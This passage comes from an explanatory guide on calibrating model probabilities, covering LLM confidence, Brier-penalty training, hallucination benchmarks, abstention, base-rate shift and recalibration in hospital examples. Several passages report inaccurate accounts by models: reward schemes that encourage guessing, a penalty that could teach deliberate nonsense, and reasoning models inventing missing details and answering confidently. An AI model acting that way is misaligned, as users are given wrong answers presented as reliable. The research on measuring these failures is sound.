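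The methods can also contradict one another. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked confidence during conversations about trivia. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the token likelihood of the answer rose while the stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 cases. Other models showed different patterns, but their signals disagreed too. Developers therefore can't reuse a threshold chosen for one kind of confidence with another, and they should test the threshold again if they replace the model.

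### Training that rewards honest confidence

Many developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing just as plain grading does. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after each answer, and subtracted a penalty known as the Brier score, the squared gap between *q* and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The reward is

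1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one.

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

The average score is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the probability *p* that the answer is right, and it is then *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.20 if it is 100%. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model scores highest by giving the answer that is most likely to be right.

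Some penalties for dishonest confidence can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, and is honestly reported as such, would score an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0. Training could then teach a model to give nonsense and report no confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that penalties with a suitable upper limit, like the Brier score, avoid this problem.

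In one study, researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

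| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, plus a second model as predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Usual reward, plus a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

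The penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On the other datasets, the usual reward made calibration worse than before training. The new reward roughly halved the original error, but the remaining average of 21 percentage points is still large. A user who accepted only answers above 75% confidence on an unfamiliar subject could not count on three quarters of them being right.

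The new method also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving the number. This helped, but most of the improvement came from the new reward. Without the analysis, the error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the usual reward reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In mathematics, the new reward lost its advantage over a separate predictor. Both reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but the predictor ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The predictor would be the better choice for deciding when to abstain, if the developer has the resources to run two models. Damani and colleagues matched its AUROC by first training on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, but accuracy on subjects outside mathematics then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

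The model sometimes gave conflicting answers to the same question on different attempts. At most one of them can be right, so its confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. A model that gives one date with 70% confidence and another with 60% exceeds that limit. The totals came close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets.

### What trained confidence tracks

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026) helps to explain why calibration fades on unfamiliar subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open-weight models to estimate their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They kept whole topics out of the training data for testing.

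With multiple-choice questions they could calculate two quantities exactly. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is

1 − *H*/log *M*,

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always chooses the same one.

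A model's consistency can be very different from its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is correct and 1% if it isn't.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics outside the training data. Some of this gain may come from measuring confidence differently, since the researchers asked the models for a written number before training and used a probe afterwards.

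On new medical topics, the accuracy that one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted for itself had a correlation of 0.81 with its actual accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. The model was overconfident about many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic topics in the test were much closer to those in the training data than the medical ones were.

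To check that closeness to the training data was the reason, Yax and colleagues tested every model on all the datasets. Models that had learned to predict their accuracy in arithmetic could still do so on other arithmetic questions, but in science and medicine their confidence followed consistency more closely. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the less the questions resembled the training data, the less confidence tracked accuracy and the more it tracked consistency.

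Consistency is still useful on new subjects because a competent model tends to be consistent when it is right. But it can't expose an error that the model makes every time, which is also why agreement among repeated answers missed six errors in the trivia test. A firmly learned falsehood may look the same as a firmly learned fact in the model's internal state. The study covered only small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger ones may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a hospital that wants a chatbot to abstain on questions about the hospital's drug list should collect answers about that list, marked right or wrong, rather than rely on confidence training in general medicine.

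### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions from 42 fields, including law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain how it works. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *s*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of each, then

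accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *s* + *i* + *a*),

hallucination rate = *i* / (*s* + *i* + *a*).

The second formula leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. It gives the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late October rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's newer flagship therefore guesses more often than the one it replaced, though it also ranks second among all models for accuracy.

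A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. One that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an accuracy of 0%. Artificial Analysis combines the two measures in an index, 100 × (*c* − *i*) divided by the number of questions, where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. The index works like a confidence target of 50%. A model that always said "I don't know" would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, because only three models scored above zero. The highest score was 4.8. Within a year, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on an updated version of the test.

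Models can earn similar scores while giving very different numbers of wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43 on the older version of the benchmark in September 2026. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 15%, or about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions overall. Astra answered 63% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, or about 19 wrong answers per 100.

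The choice between such models depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The next table applies Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule to the October figures. The accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its index of 48 and its hallucination rate.

| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Score at a 50% target | Score at a 75% target | Score at a 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
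| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, Claude Opus 5.5 is the best of the three. Carbon leads at targets of 50% and 75%, and Argon leads at 90%, where one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude Opus 5.5 because the prompts didn't mention these penalties. It might have abstained more often if the question had stated a target of 90%, but we can't tell from the published figures.

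### Questions that have no answer

AA-Omniscience contains only questions with known answers. People also ask chatbots questions that nobody could answer without more information. For example, a dog owner might say that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Even a model with wider knowledge should respond by asking for the weight.

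*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lack necessary details or leave the user's intention unclear. Others rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion as if it were a fact, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out the false premise could count as abstaining. A small language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had also marked.

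The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally often.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to abstain. They compared two reasoning models with the versions they were trained from, and abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often made up the missing information. Sometimes they gave a definite final answer even though their written reasoning included the fact that a detail was missing. Letting a model reason longer made it more accurate on ordinary questions but generally less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. A carefully written instruction to abstain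 where appropriate increased abstention, though the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

That test used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems. The effect of reasoning training is more likely to have lasted where developers still reward only right answers, because such training never rewards a model for saying it does not know.

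*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a later study of reasoning models, found that the models' internal states indicated whether a problem was solvable, but that the models still failed to abstain from answering unsolvable ones. If that also holds for newer models, a developer could use the internal signal to trigger abstention, without waiting for the model to express doubt.

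## Preparing for costs, base rates and inputs unknown at training time

A developer trains a model on records from one place and period, but people may use it for years afterwards and in other places. Four things can change between training and use, and each needs a different response.

| What changes | Example | Response | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | A safer antibiotic makes needless treatment less harmful | Move the threshold and keep the probabilities | The new costs |
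| Base rate | Sepsis becomes more common in an outbreak, but patients with and without it look as they did before | Multiply the odds by a fixed factor | The new base rate, or a good estimate of it |
| Inputs | A nearby hospital closes, and frailer patients arrive | Check the estimates for the new kinds of patient | Local outcomes, or old records that cover such patients |
| Link between inputs and outcome | A new laboratory machine gives higher lactate readings for the same blood | Recalibrate or retrain | Local outcomes |

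### When costs change

Suppose the sepsis hospital switches to an antibiotic that halves the harm of a false alarm. A miss is now 170/15 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 85/15, so the treatment threshold falls from 15% to 15/185, or about 8%. The 180 patients with a 10% estimate now get treatment. The estimates stay the same, because a patient's chance of sepsis doesn't depend on how much harm the treatment does.

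### When the base rate changes

A model trained on data in which half the cases are positive gives a patient 90%. In the clinic that uses it, only 2% of patients have the disease. If patients with the disease look the same in both places, and so do patients without it, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9. When the base rate falls from 50% to 2%, the base-rate odds fall from 1 (0.5/0.5) to 1/49 (0.02/0.98), so the new odds are 9/49, a probability of about 16%.

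Counting patients gives the same answer. Odds of 9 to 1 in a sample where half the patients have the disease mean that such readings are nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. Suppose the rates are 45% and 5%. Out of 10,000 patients at the clinic, 200 have the disease, and 90 of them have these readings. So do 490 of the 9,800 patients without the disease. The disease is therefore present in 90 of the 580 patients with these readings, or about 16%.

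The clinic could instead keep the original estimates and raise the threshold to 84%, which is equivalent to a 10% threshold on the corrected estimates. If it applied the 10% threshold to the original estimates, it would treat many people whose risk is well below 1%.

The next table applies the formula to an outbreak that raises the hospital's base rate of sepsis from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25.

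| Original estimate | Patients per 1,000 before | Patients per 1,000 in the outbreak | Corrected estimate | Sepsis cases in the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 364 | 4% | 16 |
| 5% | 200 | 189 | 11% | 20 |
| 10% | 180 | 180 | 20% | 36 |
| 20% | 120 | 133 | 36% | 48 |
| 40% | 100 | 134 | 60% | 80 |

At the threshold of 15%, the hospital should now also treat the patients whose original estimate was 10%.

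Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the formula's assumption often holds in diagnosis, where the disease produces the readings and only its frequency differs between populations. The assumption is less natural when the readings describe causes of a later event, such as a heart attack in ten years' time. The sepsis model covers both cases, because some patients are already infected on admission and others catch an infection in hospital.

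### A base rate changed on purpose

Developers sometimes change the base rate in the training data to give a learning method more positive cases. The Kawasaki disease model, which predicted about 18 times as many coronary aneurysms as occurred, had a training set in which 39 of 1,635 children (2.4%) originally had an aneurysm. Oversampling raised this to 802 of 1,635 (49%), according to *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*.

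The odds formula shows how large the distortion should be. Changing the base rate from 49% back to 2.4% divides the odds by about 39, so an estimate of 50% should become 2.5%. The researchers used an intercept correction, which adds one constant to every patient's score before the model converts it to a probability. This also multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, but one estimated from labelled cases instead of calculated from two known base rates. The correction fixed the predicted total and reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between estimate and outcome, from 0.201 to 0.022.

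The lower Brier score shows that the correction removed a gross error, but not that the model is informative. Only 16 of the 699 children in the validation set had an aneurysm, so a model that predicted the base rate for every child would also score about 0.022. The model's AUROC of 0.73 is better evidence, but with so few aneurysms its confidence interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.87.

The correction also had to be different at a second hospital, where 9.7% of the children had an aneurysm. The uncorrected model predicted about five times as many aneurysms as occurred. With the first hospital's correction, it would probably have predicted only about a quarter of the actual number. The researchers fitted a new constant to the second hospital's cases, which brought the ratio of observed to predicted aneurysms from 0.21 to 1.00 and the Brier score from 0.241 to 0.089. Predicting the base rate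 for every child would have scored slightly better, at 0.088. The corrected model still overestimated the risk for children it placed above 20%, and no single constant can fix that without making the other estimates worse.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

A hospital may not know its new base rate until months of outcomes have come in. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it from the model's outputs for new patients, without any labels:

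1. Average the model's estimates over the new patients, and take the result as a first guess at the base rate.
2. Correct every original estimate with the odds formula, using that guess.
3. Average the corrected estimates to get a better guess.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the guess stops changing.

This is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting models when some data, here the labels, are missing. In the outbreak, the original estimates average 11.5%, which is too low because they still reflect the old base rate. The second guess is 12.8%, the eleventh is 19%, and the process settles at the true value of 20%.

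An older method uses only the flags. Before the outbreak, the 15% threshold caught 64% of the patients with sepsis and flagged 17.3% of the others. In the outbreak it flags 26.7% of all patients. If the two rates haven't changed, the base rate must be

(26.7 − 17.3) / (64 − 17.3) = 20%.

Saerens and his coauthors compared the two methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, then tested them on data where 20% of cases were positive.

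| Dataset | Base rate by EM | Base rate from flags | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM recovered most of the accuracy that a known base rate would have given on the diabetes and liver data. On artificial data, it still worked reasonably well with only 100 new cases. When the base rate had not changed, applying the correction lowered accuracy very slightly, so Saerens and colleagues recommend first testing whether the new base rate differs from the old one by more than chance would explain.

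The method needs enough new cases, reasonably accurate probabilities, and positive and negative cases that look as they did in training. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) explains that EM finds the true base rate if nothing else has changed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the model must be fully calibrated beforehand, and that weaker forms of calibration are not enough.

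Tests of Jev, a recent commercial model, show how much the starting calibration matters. Jev returns probabilities for any set of options the user defines, and its vendor describes it as calibrated. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) resampled test sets to change how common each class was. Jev has no training base rate for a given task, so they used its average prediction on earlier unlabelled cases instead.

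On a hate speech dataset, EM reduced Jev's calibration error only from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating with labelled cases before applying EM reduced it to 0.071. Most of the error did not come from the change in base rates. Even before the change, Jev and two similar models gave hate speech an average probability of 44% to 58%, although it made up 31% of the cases. EM relies on estimates that were right for the old population, so it can't repair a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

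### When the inputs or their link to the outcome change

A hospital can't always tell from unlabelled cases which kind of change has happened. Suppose it sees only the outbreak's distribution of estimates, with 134 patients at 40% instead of 100, and so on. If sepsis has become more common and patients with and without it look as they did before, there are 200 cases. But if a nearby hospital has closed and more patients with worrying readings are arriving, each with the same risk as earlier patients with those readings, the original estimates are still right and there are only 115 cases. The odds correction would then make the estimates too high.

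The two explanations fit the unlabelled data equally well, so the hospital needs outcomes to choose between them. Among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, about 60% will develop sepsis if the base rate has changed and about 40% if only the inputs have. The outcomes of about 100 of these patients would usually be enough to tell which has happened. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related kind of prediction. When nothing restricts what may have changed, unlabelled inputs can show that the inputs differ, but only labelled local cases can provide the missing guarantee.

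A change in inputs can also spoil calibration even when each patient's risk stays the same. The 100 patients at 40% included 50 with a risk of 20% and 50 with a risk of 60%, whom a kidney test could tell apart. If the closure brings in more kidney patients, so that they make up 80% of this group, the model still reports 40% although the group's actual frequency has risen to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 52%.

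The hospital can sometimes correct for this by reweighting old labelled records. It would count each old kidney patient 1.6 times (0.8/0.5) and each of the others 0.4 times (0.2/0.5), which gives the frequency of 52% without waiting for new outcomes. With many inputs, developers usually estimate the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibration for language models that grade other models' answers, states two conditions for reweighting. The link between inputs and outcome must be the same in the old and new data, and the old data must cover the new kinds of case. Reweighting would fail if the first hospital had never admitted kidney patients, because there would be no such records to reweight, or if it had never recorded kidney function, because nobody would know which records to reweight.

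When the link between readings and outcomes changes, old outcomes no longer show what new readings mean. If the new laboratory machine measures lactate 0.5 units higher than the old one, every patient's sepsis score rises by 0.3, because the model adds 0.6 for each unit. An engineer who knew about the machine could subtract the 0.5. Otherwise, the hospital would have to discover the error from patients' outcomes.

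### Predicting losses before outcomes are known

Before a hospital adopts a model, it would like to know how much harm the model's mistakes will do there. If the estimates are calibrated for its patients, it can work this out without any labels. The essay from ICLR Blogposts gives the formula for *N* new cases:

average cost ≈ (1/*N*) Σ [*p* × cost if positive + (1 − *p*) × cost if negative],

where the sum runs over the cases, *p* is the estimate for each, and the costs are those of the action that the hospital would take.

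Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of estimates as in the outbreak, a threshold of 10%, and costs of 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. It would leave patients with estimates of 2% and 5% untreated. The estimates imply about 17 misses and 349 false alarms, for a total cost of about 500. Treating everyone should cost 885, so the model looks worth using.

If the estimates are right for these patients, so is the forecast. But if the true base rate is 20%, there will be 36 misses and 283 false alarms, for a total cost of 607. The hospital would have expected fewer than half of those misses, and it could not have detected the error from the unlabelled data. The right odds correction would have made the forecast accurate. It would also have raised the estimated risk for the patients at 5% to 11%, which is high enough to justify treatment, and treating them lowers the cost to about 596.

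In the ICLR Blogposts essay's example, a bank chooses the risk of default above which it refuses loans. If its model is calibrated, the bank can choose this threshold before any borrower has defaulted and still get close to the highest possible profit. It lends too little if the model exaggerates the risk and too much if the model understates it.

Other methods predict accuracy at a new site directly. One of them chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy. If a model was right on 90% of old cases, the developer finds the threshold that 90% of them exceed. If 84% of new cases exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 84%.

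Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that calibrating a model for a new population, estimating that population's base rate and predicting the model's accuracy on it are equivalent problems, so a perfect method for one could be used to solve the other two. A vendor who promises to predict accuracy at any new hospital without labels is therefore also promising to solve calibration there, and should say what the method assumes about how the population there differs. These assumptions often fail in practice. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy forecasts based on confidence got worse when the data changed naturally.

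### Guarantees for users with unknown costs

A developer who doesn't know the users' exact costs or base rates may still know their likely range. Suppose the sepsis model will go to hospitals that all use a 10% threshold but have base rates between 5% and 20%. Converted to the model's original scale, their thresholds run from about 5% to 19%. Flores and colleagues point out that the model then has to be calibrated only within that range. An error that turns 60% into 70%, for example, would not change any of these hospitals' decisions. Flores and colleagues also propose scoring models by their average cost over the plausible range of base rates.

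Full calibration is much harder when a model predicts many classes. A model that diagnoses skin disease might give a probability for each of seven conditions. Even if it rounds each probability to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 possible combinations, and checking them all would require enough labelled patients for each one.

In 2021, Zhao, Kim and colleagues, in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker condition called decision calibration, which covers only errors that could affect somebody's decision. Let *y* be the real outcome and ŷ an outcome drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. Let δ be a rule that chooses an action from those probabilities, and ℓ the cost of the result. The model is decision calibrated for a set of users if

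E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(*y*, δ(p̂))]

for every cost function in the set and every rule that would be best under one of those cost functions. In words, the cost that a user calculates from the model equals the average cost that the user will actually pay.

This guarantees that each user does at least as well, on average, by acting on the probabilities with her own costs as by using the rule meant for any other user in the set. It also guarantees that she knows her average loss in advance. The condition a model has to meet depends on who the users are. Calibrated confidence in the model's top answer is enough for people who only choose between giving the likeliest answer and abstaining, as in Chow's rule, but not for a surgeon choosing between operations.

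The condition becomes practical when each user has only a few actions to choose from. With three actions, a user's rule divides patients into three groups, and the average predicted probabilities in each group must match the observed frequencies. The recalibration algorithm searches for the division with the largest mismatch, shifts the predictions in each group to remove it, and repeats. The number of labelled cases it needs grows manageably with the numbers of classes and actions.

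Zhao and colleagues tried the algorithm on a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, the real loss was generally much higher than the model had predicted, but recalibration made the predicted and real losses almost match. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, the algorithm narrowed this gap more than a standard method did, and decisions improved slightly. The benefit was smaller for a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The guarantee covers only averages over the whole population, so patients with an unusual skin type may still get poor estimates.

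For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers have measured the most that miscalibration could cost any user. They call this the calibration decision loss:

max E[ℓ(*p*, *y*) − ℓ(κ(*p*), *y*)].

Here ℓ(*p*, *y*) is the cost to a user who acts on the estimate *p* when the outcome is *y*, and κ is any rule for replacing one estimate with another. The maximum is over all replacement rules and all users' cost functions within a fixed size limit. If this maximum is near zero, no user could gain much by adjusting the estimates before acting on them.

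Nobody can measure this in general. If a model gives each patient a slightly different number, such as 40.12%, each number has only one outcome to check it against, which can't show whether it is right. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite number of labelled cases is enough, even if the replacement rule has to be smooth. The measurement becomes possible if the rule has to keep patients in the same order, which is a reasonable limit for a model that ranks patients well. The paper also proves that, given enough labelled cases, a common recalibration method called isotonic regression produces one set of estimates that serves each user about as well as the best order-preserving adjustment for that user's own costs.

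A developer can check for this kind of loss with the cutoff calibration error, introduced in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025). It is the largest gap between predicted and observed cases over any range of estimates, as a share of all patients. For the original sepsis model, the largest gap is 2 cases per 1,000 patients, for estimates from 5% to 20%. For the doubled model, it is 100 per 1,000. If the cost of an action differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes, an order-preserving adjustment of the estimates can reduce a user's average cost per patient by at most twice this error, which is 0.004 for the original model and 0.2 for the doubled one.

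*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that the protection against adjustments that change the order weakens as the number of actions grows. This is a small drawback for a ward that chooses between two or three actions. A bigger limitation for hospitals is that all these guarantees apply only to the population that supplied the labelled cases. They protect a user whose costs the developer didn't know only if that user's patients come from the same population.

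### Finding the cause before recalibrating

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* that when a model is miscalibrated at a new hospital, the hospital should find out why before following the usual advice to recalibrate it with local data. In their example, a model from Hospital A predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. It does badly at Hospital B because pathologists there grade tumours differently, so Hospital B recalibrates it. If Hospital B's grading is unusual, the recalibrated model will do worse than the original in most other places. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the original will soon be the better model at Hospital B too.

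Swaminathan and colleagues collected cases in which researchers had looked for the cause.

| Prediction | Error at the new site | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delirium in intensive care | Risk too high | Hospitals differed in whom they admitted and how they sedated them |
| Prostate cancer | Risk too low | Doctors now took 12 tissue samples instead of six, and clinics recorded family history less fully than the original trial |
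| Atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder | Risk too low | The model came from the general community, but the new patients had had strokes |
| Heart and metabolic disease | Risk too high | More people took statins and blood pressure drugs, and the studies defined heart disease differently |
| Dementia | Low risks too low, high risks too high | The new patients were older, and weight and cholesterol have a different link to dementia at that age |

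In the dementia study, the estimates were still wrong after an intercept correction, as one would expect when the link between inputs and outcome has changed. Many of these causes would also apply elsewhere. For example, a clinic that knows its family histories are incomplete can expect the same error in the prostate model before it collects any outcomes. However, most of these are plausible explanations that the researchers did not test directly, and several causes may have acted together.

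Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every hospital can check a model for itself. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so a separate study at each would be too slow and expensive. They acknowledge that finding causes takes expertise and good data, which a small hospital may also lack.

Their argument is strongest against publishing a recalibrated model as an improvement for everyone. It is weaker for a hospital that already uses the model, because patients would get wrong risk estimates during the investigation. Such a hospital could recalibrate temporarily while it looks for the cause. If only the base rate has changed, one odds factor should correct every risk group, so a group whose estimates are still wrong suggests another cause. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*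 (2026) similarly treats a change in the default rate on loans as one possible explanation to test.

The researchers who built the Kawasaki disease model could not explain why aneurysms were four times as common at the second hospital. They mention, as possible causes, genetic differences between regions and differences in how quickly and accurately doctors recognise and treat the disease. The second hospital's correction should last if the cause is genetic, but if the cause is late treatment, the correction will start to overestimate the risk as soon as treatment improves.

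## Checking the probabilities before relying on them

To find out whether a model's probabilities are right for a new group of cases, someone has to compare them with outcomes from that group. The check has six steps: gather labelled cases, compare the probabilities with observed frequencies, compute summary scores, repeat the comparison for separate groups and kinds of question, recalibrate if necessary, and test the result on fresh cases.

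Jev, the commercial model in the hate speech test above, makes a good example because its probabilities are the whole product. The start-up TypeSafe AI released it in September 2026. A user supplies a text or record along with some questions, and Jev returns numbers instead of text. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes three kinds of question:

- A yes/no question returns the probability that a statement is true.
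- A choice question returns a probability for each option in a list.
- A score question returns a position on a scale whose levels the user describes.

Almeida (2026), the company's founder, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that all answers come with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores". Similar products soon followed, and by October *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) listed ones from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. Willison points out that Jev gives no reasons for its numbers, which makes testing even more important than with an ordinary language model.

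### Gathering labelled cases

The labelled cases should be a random sample of the ones the model will handle. If a hospital knows the outcome only for patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, the observed frequencies will be too high for everyone else.

Chance also limits what a small sample can show. If the true frequency is *p* and there are *n* cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the observed frequency, is

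√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 100 cases and a true frequency of 80%, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. In about 95% of samples, the observed frequency falls within two standard errors of the true frequency.

| Cases with a true frequency of 80% | Standard error | Range of most observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 64% to 96% |
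| 100 | 4 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 2 points | 76% to 84% |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 78% to 82% |

If 74 of the 100 cases turn out positive, the model may still be calibrated. To halve the sampling error, the hospital needs four times as many cases.

These numbers apply to each level of the estimate, not to the whole sample. A random sample of 100 patients from the sepsis hospital would include only about ten with an estimate of 40%. The hospital can label extra patients who have high estimates, because this doesn't change how often patients at each level have sepsis. To compute an overall score, it would then have to weight each level by its real share of patients. It must not add patients because they had sepsis, since that would raise the measured frequency of sepsis at every level.

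### Comparing estimates with frequencies

The next step is to group the cases by estimate and count the outcomes in each group. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) did this with messages from Banking77, a public collection of bank customers' questions. Jev had to assign each message to one of 77 kinds of request. In this table, the figures for answers below 100% are calculated from the other figures.

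| Jev's confidence | Share of answers | Average confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Below 100% | 59% | about 80% | about 67% |
| All answers | 100% | 88.1% | 79.5% |

Jev was overconfident on these messages, mostly when its confidence was below the top of the scale. Answers with a confidence between 60% and 70% were right only 44% of the time. A bank could reasonably let software act on answers with 100% confidence, but if it let software act on every answer above 60%, it would send many customers to the wrong department.

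Jev also gave the correct option a probability of exactly 0 for 6.2% of the messages. A bank that tried Jev's second choice whenever the first failed would still not find the right answer for these customers.

The whole run cost about nine cents. For most companies, nearly all the expense of such a test comes from labelling the cases.

### The Brier score and expected calibration error

Two summary scores are common. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimate *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

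Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)².

Expected calibration error (ECE) needs groups of cases with similar estimates, called bins. If bin *b* has *n_b* of the *N* cases, an average estimate *p_b* and an observed frequency *f_b*, then

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |*p_b* − *f_b*|.

Lower values are better for both. With multiple-choice questions, researchers usually compute ECE from the probability of the top option alone, and count the outcome as 1 if that option was right.

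For the sepsis model, predicted and observed cases differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 in the five groups, so the ECE is 4/1,000, or 0.004. The next table gives both scores for the three models from the first section.
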